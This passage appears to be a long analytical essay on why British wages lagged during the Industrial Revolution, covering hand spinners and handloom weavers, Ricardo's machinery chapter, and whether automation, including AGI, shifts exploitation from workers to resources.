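It is also unclear how much of the growth in productivity came from machines in particular. Bouscasse and colleagues treat productivity as everything that land, labour and capital can't explain, which includes better institutions, foreign trade and the exploitation of colonies. Productivity by this measure began growing around 1600, long before Arkwright. Crafts estimates that steam added only about 0.02% a year to output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and about 0.4% a year between 1850 and 1870. Even in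 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers.

If there were too few machines to raise the average wage much before 1830, there were also too few to lower it much. Wages would probably have been lower without industrialisation, but the narrower claim that they would have been lower without the famous machines has much weaker support before 1830 than after it.

### Allen's case that technology caused the lag

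Allen agrees that technical progress made Britain richer, but he thinks it also delayed workers' share of the gains. He built a model of the whole economy in which output depends on land, capital and "effective labour", the number of workers multiplied by how much each can do, so an invention that doubles what each weaver can do has the same effect as doubling the number of weavers.

Suppose a workshop has ten looms and ten weavers, and an improvement lets each weaver do the work of two. The owner can't produce much more cloth until he has ten more looms. In the meantime looms are scarce and weavers plentiful, so the improvement makes an extra loom more valuable but does little for wages. Once the workshop has twenty looms, the owner needs every weaver again and has to pay more to keep them.

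For the whole economy, the process in Allen's model runs like this:

1. Technical progress speeds up. Allen estimates that it raised the effective labour of each worker by 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1801 and by 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830, so effective labour grows faster than capital.
2. Capital becomes scarce, and the profit rate rises. Employers can't easily make do with more workers instead. Allen estimates an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 0.2 in 1810, meaning that a 10% change in their relative cost changes the mix that employers use by only 2%. Profits therefore take a larger share of national income.
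3. Owners invest part of the extra profit. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landlords about 14%, while family budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Investment rises from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s.
4. Capital catches up with effective labour around the middle of the century. Profits stop gaining on wages, and from then on wages grow with output per worker.

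The low elasticity in step 2 is plausible because much of the new capital was not machinery. Every worker who moved to a town needed a house, a street and some sort of drain, and extra labour could not replace them. Britain built its towns as cheaply as it could, and Allen argues that this explains some of the bad housing that Ashton blamed on taxes and war.

In Allen's account, workers funded the Industrial Revolution by going without a pay rise, because their employers saved money that workers would have spent. He doesn't deny that war and the Corn Laws mattered, but he suspects they were incidental because his model tracks the stagnation and recovery of wages without them. That conclusion seems hasty. A model can fit the trend without them because population growth, war and expensive food all held real wages down in the same years.

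He then simulated the period again, changing one thing at a time. When he kept technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not rise. When he kept the technology but removed population growth, wages rose almost as fast as output per worker and the pause disappeared. Allen concludes that the pause required both technical progress and population growth. He argues that population growth alone could not have caused it, because population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly.

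### Evidence that separates the two accounts

Allen and Bouscasse et al. both find that population growth held wages back, and neither finds that technology lowered the average wage. They disagree about whether technology also shifted income from workers to owners while capital was catching up.

Labour's share of income is the best test of Allen's mechanism, which works by reducing that share. He fitted his model to shares of 68% in 1770 and 58% in 1860, so the size of the fall was an input and the model succeeds only in reproducing its timing. If the share hardly fell, as Crafts and most other estimates suggest, the model explains a large fall that did not happen.

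The profit rate is also evidence against Allen's model, though weaker evidence because nobody measured it directly. In the model it should climb after 1800, when technical progress speeds up, but in Crafts's estimates it rises from 9.8% in 1770 to 15.3% in 1800, then stays between 14% and 16% until 1840.

The best evidence for Allen's view is the rise in investment from 6% to 11% of national income, which had to come from someone's savings. If capitalists and landlords saved at the rates Allen estimates, Crafts's income shares imply investment of only about 7% in 1840, while Allen's imply about 9%. Crafts's figures therefore fit the rise only if owners also began to save a larger part of their income. They may well have done so, since they could invest in canals and railways, but this is an extra assumption.

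The two sides disagree on when wages stalled. Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's wage series, in which wages fall slightly during the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800. In Allen's series, wages stall from 1800 to 1830. A shortage of capital that began after 1800 can't explain slow wage growth before then, whereas population growth can explain slow growth in either period.

They also explain the recovery differently. Allen argues that wages rose once there was enough capital, while Bouscasse and colleagues argue that coal had freed the economy from its dependence on land, so population growth no longer lowered pay much. Both changes happened, and wage figures alone can't show which mattered more. Bouscasse and colleagues may also overstate how far population growth would have cut wages. They estimate that before 1760 a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54%, which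 in a simple competitive economy would give landowners 54% of national income. Landowners received about 22% in 1770. The gap narrows if land and labour were hard to substitute for each other, but the estimate still looks high.

Population growth seems to have held down the average wage most, with war making some years much worse. A shortage of capital may have further delayed wage growth after 1800, though the evidence for a large shift of income from workers to owners is weak. Neither explanation gives much support to The Economist's verdict that politicians were the villains. Parliament made bread more expensive than necessary, but it did not cause the population boom, and repealing the Corn Laws thirty years earlier would have left most of the wage lag in place.

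## Which workers did machines make poorer, and what changed that?

Average wages grew slowly in these years, but two large British trades lost most of their income. Hand spinning began to disappear in the 1780s, and handloom weavers' pay collapsed after 1806. The spinners are easier to overlook because wage books rarely recorded women who worked at home and were paid by weight.

### Hand spinners

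Before the 1770s, women and children across Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home, usually for a merchant who supplied the fibre. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, did this work around 1770, probably more than worked in any other occupation outside farming. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, cite the historian Craig Muldrew's estimate of more than a million by 1750. The counts differ partly because many women spun only in the winter months or between other jobs.

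In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered mules cut it to 300 by about 1795, according to figures cited in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. No hand spinner could accept a wage low enough to compete. Cotton spinners lost their work first, and wool and flax spinners later.

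Humphries and Schneider (2018) note in *Stranded spinsters* that the mills paid about twice what hand spinning had. But the early mills stood beside fast rivers in places such as the Peak District. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could not take a mill job without moving her family, and the mill had little work for her husband. Many owners hired orphans from the workhouses instead. By 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in the new factory jobs, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

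Nobody collected unemployment figures, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about women's work at different dates. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes what work women could get. Of the 1,563 that replied, 14% had none for them and 34% had little or irregular work. Among the places that appear in both sources, more than 40% had spinning in Young's time and none had it by the 1830s, when half reported little or irregular work for women. Arable farms also needed fewer women by then, so the replies reflect lost fieldwork as well as lost spinning. But several parishes mentioned the end of spinning without being asked, so farming was probably not the main cause.

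Historians disagree about how much spinners had earned, and therefore about how much a family lost. Allen, who thinks high wages prompted the invention of spinning machines, used figures that reach 8d (old pence) a day by 1750. Humphries and Schneider collected more than 2,500 records of spinners' pay, most of them from account books, and found that the great majority earned 3d or 4d. Travellers like Young tended to quote what a "brisk" girl could make.

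Even at the lower figure of 3.5d a day, a wife who spun full-time added 31% to the pay of a farm labourer, who earned about 11.4d a day in the 1770s. If she lost that work and found no other, his real wage had to rise by 31% before the family could buy as much as before. In Crafts's series, the average worker's purchasing power did not rise by that much until the 1840s. This estimate is rough. Few women spun six full days a week and some found other work, but farm labourers' real wages also grew more slowly than the average. A pamphleteer of about 1794, whose protest Fordham University reprints, called it "a mockery of misery" to tell a mother to set her children to work where there was no wool.

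### Handloom weavers

Machines made the weavers richer before they made them poor. Spinning mills turned out far more yarn than the existing weavers could use, and manufacturers bid for anyone who could work a loom. In a memoir excerpted in *William Radcliffe on the effects of technological change in the cotton industry*, Radcliffe, who had spun as a child and then woven, recalled that any careful young weaver could save enough to set up as a manufacturer. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's. He also gives these figures for the cotton trade:

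| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0% | none | 37,000 |
| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

The first power loom to pay its way was slower than a man. It averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute over the day, against 65 for a good hand weaver. But mill owners could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, they hired women to mind it for less than a hand weaver earned, and a new machine for stiffening the yarn allowed one woman to mind two looms. (Radcliffe, the weaver who had done so well, held the patent on that machine with his employee Thomas Johnson.)

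The hand weavers' high pay also helped the power loom, because it kept cloth expensive. A standard piece sold for about 300d in the boom years, and at that price the loom covered its costs at 33 passes a minute. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only their old rate, the piece would have sold for 245d and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed that engineers reached only around 1820. He suspects that without the boom nobody would have paid to develop the loom that far.

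Handloom weavers earned 240 pence (d) a week in 1806, 99d in 1820 and 75d in 1830. Cotton factory workers earned about 120d in both 1806 and 1820. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings (s) a week in 1814 and 12s in 1833. After rent and loom repairs, the family had 46s 9d left for food and clothes in 1814 and 7s 9d in 1833. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a handloom weaver.

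The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* attributes this collapse to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820. The dates fit badly, because weavers' pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, yet in 1820 power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. Over the same years, 56,000 more people took up hand weaving, which was cheap to start and easy to learn. This influx and a slump in trade after the war probably caused much of the early fall in pay. The power loom better explains what came next. By the mid-1820s it worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, so pay could not recover, and from the 1830s the trade disappeared.

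Machines contributed even to the overcrowding in weaving, since cheap machine-spun yarn had drawn people into the trade. But the overcrowding makes it harder to attribute falling wages simply to the arrival of a machine.

The historian David Landes argued that many handloom weavers stayed in the trade out of pride in their independence. But cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, many of them women and children, so there were few jobs to move to. Factory work expanded in the 1820s and 1830s, but too late for many older weavers.

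### Breaking the machines

The Luddites began smashing machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. According to The Victorian Web, they destroyed about a thousand machines, worth £6,000 to £10,000, between March 1811 and February 1812. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*.

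The Nottinghamshire men made their living on stocking frames and did not object to the machines as such. According to Murray State University, they objected to wide frames, which masters used to make cheap, shoddy stockings, and to the hiring of workers who had not served the legal seven-year apprenticeship. Their complaint was about who used the machines and for what, so it is weak evidence that new machinery alone had impoverished them.

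There is better evidence from the Captain Swing riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found more riots where farmers had adopted the machines. Unrest might have affected what farmers bought, so the paper also predicted adoption from the share of heavy soil in each parish, which rioters could not change, and still found that the machines were an important cause. Heavy soil may also have affected how much winter work there was, which would make this result less certain. Riots were fewer where workers could find other jobs, and more common where enclosure had already made them poor. As with the spinners, the harm depended heavily on what other work was available.

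### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the day, told his fellow members of Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he wrote that he had changed his mind, and that economic principles supported workers' belief that machines often harmed them.

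His example covers three years in the business of a capitalist who farms and also makes the other necessities that workers buy. The capitalist has £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. The other £13,000, which I'll call the wage fund, is a stock of food and necessities that pays the year's wages.

1. In an ordinary year the workers produce goods worth £15,000. The owner keeps £2,000 as profit, which is 10% on his capital, and has £13,000 left to pay the next year's wages.
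2. The next year he sets half the workers to build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, and gets a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500.
3. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, so only £5,500 remains for wages. His capital is still £20,000, but £14,500 of it is now in buildings, tools and the machine.
4. From then on, fewer workers with the machine produce £7,500 of goods a year. That replaces the £5,500 wage fund and pays him £2,000.

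| | Before | While building | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The owner still earns £2,000 in profit, but the money for workers has fallen by 58%. Total output has halved, but he has no reason to care because he lives on the profit. He may even gain, since his £2,000 buys more if machines have made goods cheaper. Ricardo thought his earlier mistake was to assume that whatever raised owners' income must also raise the total that workers live on.

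He qualified this argument. Cheaper goods let owners save more easily, and their savings would eventually employ some of the workers again, or all of them if output grew enough. He had also assumed, for simplicity, that the machine came suddenly and was paid for with money previously spent on wages. In practice inventions come gradually, and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings, so demand for labour keeps rising, though more slowly than capital. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

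The qualification about new savings matters most. In the example, the wage fund shrinks because the owner moves men from making food to building the machine. If he pays for the machine by consuming less himself, nobody need lose their job while it is built, although the machine may still replace people later. The example therefore proves that machines *can* hurt workers as a class, which is all Ricardo said he wanted to show. It describes Lancashire poorly, because cotton output there grew enormously while weavers' pay collapsed.

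Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief from 1819, but they more or less admit that this is a guess. John Barton may also have influenced him. Barton argued in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, though Ricardo rejected his argument at the time. Ricardo's chapter also gives another explanation for hardship after 1815. A country at war employs many men as soldiers and sailors, and when peace comes they compete for ordinary jobs and push wages down.

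### Working to someone else's clock

Ricardo wrote about wages and jobs, while E.P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, wrote about what the work was like. He thought weavers lost something that higher pay would not have replaced. Families weaving at home had divided up the work, talked and sang as they worked, and chosen when to eat. Weavers held out against the power-loom sheds, where they would become "hands", "until poverty broke down all defences", in a phrase that Acemoglu and Johnson quote.

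The evidence supports him on control over time. By one account, weavers in the good years worked four days a week for 40 shillings. A spinner in a mill worked the hours the owner set, and if she left, other local owners might refuse to hire her because they had agreed not to take each other's workers. Allen's costings for the power loom show that the long day also helped make the machine profitable.

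Home workers could also have little independence. Hand spinners often depended on a single yarn merchant, who could leave them idle by not delivering fibre, an arrangement Humphries and Schneider compare to a zero-hours contract. Weavers lost much of their freedom without ever entering a mill, because it had mostly depended on being paid enough to stop work when they chose. By the 1830s the rate per piece had fallen so far that many were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, at their own looms.

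### Two conditions for sharing the gains

Acemoglu and Johnson combine Ricardo and Thompson into a theory of when machines help workers. Their first condition is that technology must create enough new work, either new tasks for people or more jobs in related industries. Employers set pay by how much one more worker would add to output, and that amount can fall even as average output rises. If ten people in a workshop make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and the owner replaces them with a machine that makes 180 pieces and needs two attendants, output per worker rises from 10 pieces to 90. But a third attendant would add almost nothing, so the owner won't hire one, and the other eight workers need jobs elsewhere.

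Their second condition is that workers have the power to bargain together and influence the government. Otherwise, owners will keep the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law restrained unions but did nothing about agreements among employers. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, workers without power are unlikely to benefit even when machines create new work.

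The weavers' boom is a counterexample. Their pay roughly doubled even though they had no vote or legal union, because mills had made yarn cheap and weavers were scarce. It is also unclear how much bargaining power could have helped them afterwards. A strong union might have kept the piece rate up in 1815, but by 1825 a higher rate for handwoven cloth would mostly have moved orders to the mills faster.

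The condition fits the mill workers better. Cotton factories employed 126,000 people in 1820 and 331,000 in 1850, and their machines became far more productive, yet factory workers' real wages hardly rose in those thirty years. A growing population and the children of weavers kept labour plentiful. Still, if power ever affected pay, one would expect it to have done so here, where profits were large and workers were in one place.

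### Were unions and reform behind the later gains?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that both conditions began to hold around 1850. Railways and heavy industry needed drivers, fitters, clerks and repairmen, and factories that used standard parts gave unskilled workers new technical jobs. Meanwhile unions gained the right to negotiate, more men could vote, and Parliament kept small children out of the mills.

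The trouble is that wages rose first. In Crafts's series, purchasing power was a third higher in 1850 than in 1820, and Acemoglu and Johnson themselves note wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Most of the reforms came later:

- **Unions.** Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824 and restricted them again in 1825. They gained secure legal status in 1871 and the right to picket peacefully in 1875.
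- **The vote.** The Reform Act of 1832 mainly helped the middle class. Many working men in towns could vote from 1867, and many in the countryside from 1884.
- **Factory Acts.** The act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited older children's hours. In 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in the mills to ten hours a day.
- **Sanitation.** An act of 1848 allowed towns to set up health boards, and one of 1875 made local authorities responsible for sewers and water.

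Of these, only the early Factory Acts and the partial freedom of unions could have affected pay before 1850, and the acts covered a small part of the workforce. So reform did not start the rise. New tasks are a more likely cause, because the first major passenger railway opened in 1830 and construction boomed in the 1840s. But Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks became widespread only after about 1850, so their account only partly explains the gains of the 1840s. Capital accumulation, which Allen stresses in his work on Engels' pause, would also fit those dates.

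Reform could have mattered more after 1860, when wages grew fastest. But if unions had been winning workers a larger share of income from employers, capital's share should have fallen, and in Allen's figures only the landowners' share fell. Unions may have kept capital's share from rising, but the wage record can be explained without assuming that.

Reform plainly changed parts of workers' lives that real wages don't measure. Laws took young children out of the mills and shortened the working day for mill women. Workers won the nine-hour day in the early 1870s through strikes, helped by a boom that left employers short of labour. Life expectancy, which had stalled despite rising pay, began to improve again in the 1870s as towns built sewers and piped in clean water. The timing suggests that higher wages alone could not make people in crowded towns healthy. Better food and milder scarlet fever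 may also have helped.

None of this reached most of the people whom machines had ruined. Parliament held an inquiry into the spinners' distress in 1780 and did nothing. It investigated the weavers in the 1830s, when their trade was already dying. The largest reform to affect their households was the New Poor Law of 1834, which aimed to cut spending on relief. Humphries and Schneider note that parishes responding to the commission behind the law often recalled the time when women had spinning work, and that the law did nothing to replace that work.

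## Can resources be exploited in the sense that workers are?

To say that a company exploits a copper deposit ordinarily means only that it uses the copper, but to say that it exploits its miners is to accuse it of wronging them. The claim that automation moves exploitation from labour to resources relies on the second meaning, so for it to be true, using the copper must wrong either the copper itself or some person. Which of these is possible depends on what makes exploitation wrong, and philosophers disagree about that.

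### Marx's unpaid hours

Marx thought that workers sell their labour because they own no land, tools or materials and would otherwise starve. In his account, employers pay them roughly what it costs to keep them alive and fit to work, which is less than they produce.

Suppose that growing a unit of corn takes half a unit of seed and one hour of labour, and that the farmer pays the worker a quarter of a unit for the hour. A unit of corn then contains that hour plus the hours that went into the seed. If *h* is the total:

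*h* = ½*h* + 1, so *h* = 2

A unit of corn takes two hours to produce, so the worker's wage of a quarter of a unit took half an hour. The worker gave an hour of labour for it, so the other half hour is unpaid. Marx called the value that workers produce in their unpaid time "surplus value", and he thought it was the source of all profit.

He divided the value of a product into three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) sets out. Constant capital is the labour already contained in materials, buildings and machines, which for a unit of corn is the hour in the seed. Variable capital is the labour contained in wages, here half an hour. Surplus value is the remaining half hour. Marx's rate of exploitation is surplus value divided by variable capital, which is 100% on this farm. His rate of profit is surplus value divided by everything the farmer laid out:

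rate of profit = ½ / (1 + ½) = 33%

A machine, like the seed, is constant capital. In Marx's view, it passes on to the product the labour people spent building it but adds no new value, however much it produces.

Most economists abandoned the labour theory of value after the 1870s. It has no good way of adding an hour of a surgeon's work to an hour of a porter's, and it cannot explain the price of land, which nobody made. It also wrongly implies that industries with many workers and few machines earn the highest rate of profit, a problem Marx knew about and tried to fix in the third volume of *Capital*. The philosopher G.A. Cohen thought the charge of exploitation could survive without the theory. He argued that even if workers don't create value, they make the things that have value, and the capitalist takes part of what those things are worth.

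### The same farm, counted in corn

The farmer could keep accounts in corn instead of hours. Growing a unit of corn uses half a unit as seed and a quarter as wages, or three quarters in all. Corn therefore yields more than it takes to make, just as labour does, and by the same reasoning it is "exploited" too.

This is true of any such farm. Let *a* be the seed needed for a unit of corn, *l* the hours of labour and *b* the corn paid for each hour. A unit of corn contains *l*/(1 − *a*) hours, so:

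- labour counts as exploited when *b* × *l*/(1 − *a*) < 1
- corn counts as exploited when *a* + *bl* < 1

Multiplying the first inequality by (1 − *a*) and rearranging gives the second. If the worker bargains the wage up to half a unit of corn, both kinds of exploitation disappear, because the worker gets back a full hour's worth of corn and the farm uses up one unit to grow one unit.

In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class*, Roemer (1982) proved the same for an economy with many goods, using steel as his example. Such an economy can produce a surplus if and only if every good takes less than one unit of itself to make. Economists call this the generalised commodity exploitation theorem. It undermines one of Marx's main reasons for centring his theory on labour, which was that only labour could produce more than it cost.

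Roemer concluded that Marx's theory is best understood as a moral one, and that it needs a moral or historical reason for counting hours of work. His own reason was that a theory of exploitation should help to explain the struggle between workers and owners, so it should identify people as exploited, not commodities such as steel or corn.

Even this does not lead straight back to labour, because one could sort people by some other good. Call people "oil exploited" if they contribute more oil to production than the goods they can afford contain. The owner of a large oil well would then probably count as exploited, however rich. Hours of work avoid this result only because everyone has roughly the same number of them to give. Roemer found that when people differ in how much they can contribute, the labour measure can also count rich people as exploited and poor people as exploiters. This is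 a serious defect in a theory that people want to apply to automation, because someone who loses a job to a machine and lives on benefits works no hours but eats bread that other people made, and so counts as an exploiter.

Fujimoto and Fujita (2008), in *A Refutation of the Commodity Exploitation Theorem*, object that the theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. They think it restates a technical condition, that the economy can produce a surplus of each good, and that exploitation arises only through prices at which people make unequal exchanges. They are right that the figure of three quarters doesn't show who gets the remaining quarter. But the half hour of unpaid labour depends on the same technical condition, so their objection also makes it harder to infer exploitation from the labour figures. Unlike the corn, the worker is a party to the exchange, has to eat and can get a bad deal,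 but the arithmetic includes none of this.

### The farm without a worker

Now suppose the farmer replaces the worker with a machine that plants and harvests the corn and repairs itself. Its fuel and parts cost a quarter of a unit for every unit of corn it grows, the same as the worker cost.

| Farm | Hours worked per unit of corn | Unpaid part of each hour | Corn used up per unit | Surplus per unit |
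|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker paid a quarter of a unit | 1 | half | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Worker paid half a unit | 1 | none | 1.00 | none |
| Machine | none | no hours to count | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The farm's surplus is the same as when it had a badly paid worker, but there is now no unpaid labour. There is no exploitation under Cohen's version of the theory either, because nobody made the corn and so nobody has lost part of what they made.

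Marxists reply that the surplus of corn is real but isn't surplus value. Suppose the farmer starts with 300 units of corn, which contain 600 hours of past labour, and uses them all for seed and upkeep of the machine. The harvest is 400 units. No one has worked, so the 400 units still contain only the original 600 hours, or an hour and a half each. If the farmer reinvests everything for ten seasons, the stock grows to about 5,300 units, each containing about seven minutes of labour. The amount of corn has grown by a third every season, but its total value is still 600 hours of labour.

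A recent model applies this reasoning to AI. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could eventually do almost any work, passes on value but creates none. The model works like this:

1. AGI has taken over a share α of the *L* units of work in the economy, so people still do (1 − α)*L*.
2. Surplus value comes only from their work. It is the gap between the value each unit creates and the wage paid for it, multiplied by (1 − α)*L*.
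3. The rate of profit is this surplus value divided by spending on wages, AGI and older equipment.
4. As α approaches 1, surplus value falls to zero, but owners still have money tied up in machines, so the rate of profit also falls to zero.

In Song's numerical example, the profit rate is 86% at the start and still 78% when replacing a worker with AGI first costs no more than the worker's wage. By the time AGI does 99% of the work, the rate is below 5%. Firms keep replacing workers because each firm saves on wages, even though the average profit rate falls. The process stops or reverses only if new kinds of work appear fast enough to keep total human labour from shrinking.

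Owners of automated firms could keep getting richer even if this result holds. Song states that the result depends on the assumption that only living labour creates value, and the corn farmer's profit rate can be zero in Marx's sense while the barn holds a third more every year. The model may still describe a real change, since an economy with no wages would hardly be the capitalism that Marx analysed. The Jacobin essay *Four Futures* takes that view and argues that without wage labour, owners could continue to make money only by charging for the use of what they control.

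In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) describes AI as an accumulation of labour and knowledge from the whole of society. On that view, the workerless farm still relies on past labour. Perhaps the people whose writing trained an AI system should have been paid for it, but that debt would be for work already done and would not grow with each new harvest.

Marx thought that capitalism damaged the land. In the first volume of *Capital* he wrote that progress in capitalist farming was progress in robbing the soil as well as the labourer, since it raised the harvest for a time by ruining the sources of lasting fertility. In a later criticism of the German socialists' programme, he insisted that nature was as much a source of useful things as labour was. But he distinguished useful things from value, and in his theory only labour creates value. For a strict Marxist, full automation would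 therefore end exploitation, because nobody would work, rather than move it from workers to resources, even if the soil were ruined.

### Unfair advantage and domination

Most philosophers now use "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage of someone, which need not involve work. In a standard example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both sides gain, but the seller has used the hiker's desperation to set the price.

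It is hard to say what makes the price unfair. An unequal division of the gains can't be the answer, because a hiker who values staying alive at $1 million gets 99.9% of them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with what a competitive market would produce if nobody were under special pressure or short of information. In 1695, John Locke similarly argued that a merchant could fairly charge the high going price for corn in a town close to famine, but that nobody should charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. By this standard, the owner of the workerless farm could still exploit people as customers, for instance by finding out who was starving and charging them more than anyone else.

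Economists have a technical definition of exploitation that applies as easily to land as to labour. In the version that Joan Robinson published in 1933, a factor of production is exploited if it earns less than its marginal product, the amount that one more unit of it adds to output. If an extra acre adds ten units of corn a year and rents for six units, the acre counts as exploited. But the loss of four units falls on the landowner, who collects the rent, rather than on the land.

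Other philosophers think exploitation is mainly about power. Nicholas Vrousalis defines it as using one's power over people to get them to do things, and profiting from it. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, describes it as making use of people by taking advantage of their vulnerability. He says we think this shameful to do and degrading to suffer, but denies that it is unjust by definition. Richard Arneson objects that anyone who sells a sandwich to a hungry person profits from a vulnerability, and that this is wrong only if the terms are unfair. Ferguson, in *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, reports that people of all political views tend to combine the two ideas and see exploitation as the unjust use of power to get unequal outcomes.

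People could still be treated unfairly or be subject to others' power after wage labour ended, because they would still have to buy food and rent homes. Neither can happen to a river or a seam of coal, which has no interests that a bad bargain could damage and does not act for reasons that someone's power could change.

### Not being needed

Losing a job to a machine is different from being exploited by its owner, and another part of Roemer's theory helps to explain why. He proposed testing for exploitation by asking what would happen if a group left with a fair share of society's property. The group is exploited if it would be better off and everyone else would be worse off. (He also required the others to dominate the group, but admitted he had no satisfactory account of dominance.) For capitalism, the fair share is an equal share of everything that people can buy and sell, such as land,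 seed and machines, but not skills.

Suppose one person in a village of ten owns all 300 units of corn. The other nine work 400 hours for 100 units in wages and harvest 400 units. After replacing the stock, the owner has 100 units left. If the nine left with nine tenths of the stock, they could grow 360 units and have 180 to eat, for less work than before. The nine are exploited because they would gain by leaving in this way, while the owner, left with 30 units of stock, would be much worse off.

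Roemer's test does not depend on a theory of value, and under it people can benefit from being exploited. The nine are better off with their jobs, because they would starve without the owner's corn. Roemer also thought that profits had been necessary in early capitalism, because nobody would have built up the capital without them. Mill workers could therefore have been exploited while industry made them richer, so rising wages in Victorian Britain do not show that exploitation had stopped.

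When the owner brings in the machine, the nine lose their wages. They would still gain by leaving with nine tenths of the stock, and the owner would still lose. So the test as it stands counts them as exploited, though the owner is taking nothing from them. To ensure that one side gains at the other's expense, Roemer later added the condition that the owner must also be worse off after leaving with only what the owner already has. This condition holds with workers, because an owner who left alone would have to plant and harvest 400 units without help. It fails with the machine, because the owner could leave with the 300 units and the machine and keep making 100 units a season.

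The nine are now excluded rather than exploited. They may still have a strong complaint about who owns the farm, and if they go hungry, they will be worse off than before. Robinson later remarked that being exploited by capitalists was nothing compared with the misery of not being exploited at all. Exploited workers also have a power that excluded people lack, because an owner who needs their work loses money when they strike. During the long transition from exploitation to exclusion, machines do most of the work, and an owner would lose less and less if the workers left.

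Marx expected capitalism to stop short of excluding workers altogether. Liu (2025) explains in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that Marx thought displaced workers would form a "reserve army" cheap enough for employers to hire again, while low wages reduced the incentive to buy machines. On this view, the unemployed are useful to employers because they hold down the wages of people with jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this means the employed are exploited, while the unemployed are victims of something else. Britain's hand spinners experienced exploitation and then exclusion, as the merchants who had held power over them came to have no use for them. Under full automation, employers might have no use even for the reserve army, because desperate people could not undercut a machine that costs less than their food.

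One objection is that the owner may have acquired the farm unjustly. Suppose the village once held the land in common and the owner fenced it off. Part of the farm then belongs to the nine by right, and if they left with it the owner would lose part of the harvest. The philosopher Hillel Steiner defines exploitation roughly as gaining more from a deal than one would have gained without some earlier injustice. But the owner of the automated farm makes no deal with the nine, so Steiner's definition would not cover the nine either, and theft would be a better word for what the owner did.

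### Who suffers when a resource runs out

The workerless farm still needs land, water, metal and fuel, and using them can wrong people in several ways.

In the simplest case, a farmer exploits a landowner who is deep in debt by renting a field from them for far less than the competitive rate. A fair rent would put this right even if the farmer went on to wear out the soil, so the wrong is done to the landowner, though people might call it exploiting the land.

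The miners who dig the ore for the machine's parts are workers, so Marx's unpaid half hour applies to them directly. If the machine is cheap partly because they earn so little, automation has moved exploitation to other workers, not from labour to resources. Hornborg's theory of unequal exchange develops this part of the relocation claim.

People who live nearby are a harder case. Suppose the farm takes so much water from a river that the wells in a village downstream run dry. The farm has harmed the villagers and saved itself money, but it would do better still if the village were empty, since nobody would complain. By Roemer's added condition, this isn't exploitation unless the water belongs to the villagers. If they had a right to it and could leave with their share, the farm would lose its crop. So the answer depends on who is entitled to the river, which no theory of exploitation can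 settle by itself. It would be closer to exploitation in Wood's sense if the farmer had chosen the site because the villagers were too poor to object, because their weakness would then be part of how the farm makes its money.

Later generations can't bargain with anyone alive now, so nobody can underpay or dominate them. Marx nevertheless wrote, in the third volume of *Capital*, that even a whole society does not own the earth and must hand it on to the next generation in a better state. If that is right, people who wear out the soil are using up something that partly belongs to their successors, who are in the same position as the villagers downstream. The size of the loss depends on what else they inherit. They can reuse the copper in old wiring, and they may have better machines and more knowledge, but they can't burn the same coal again.

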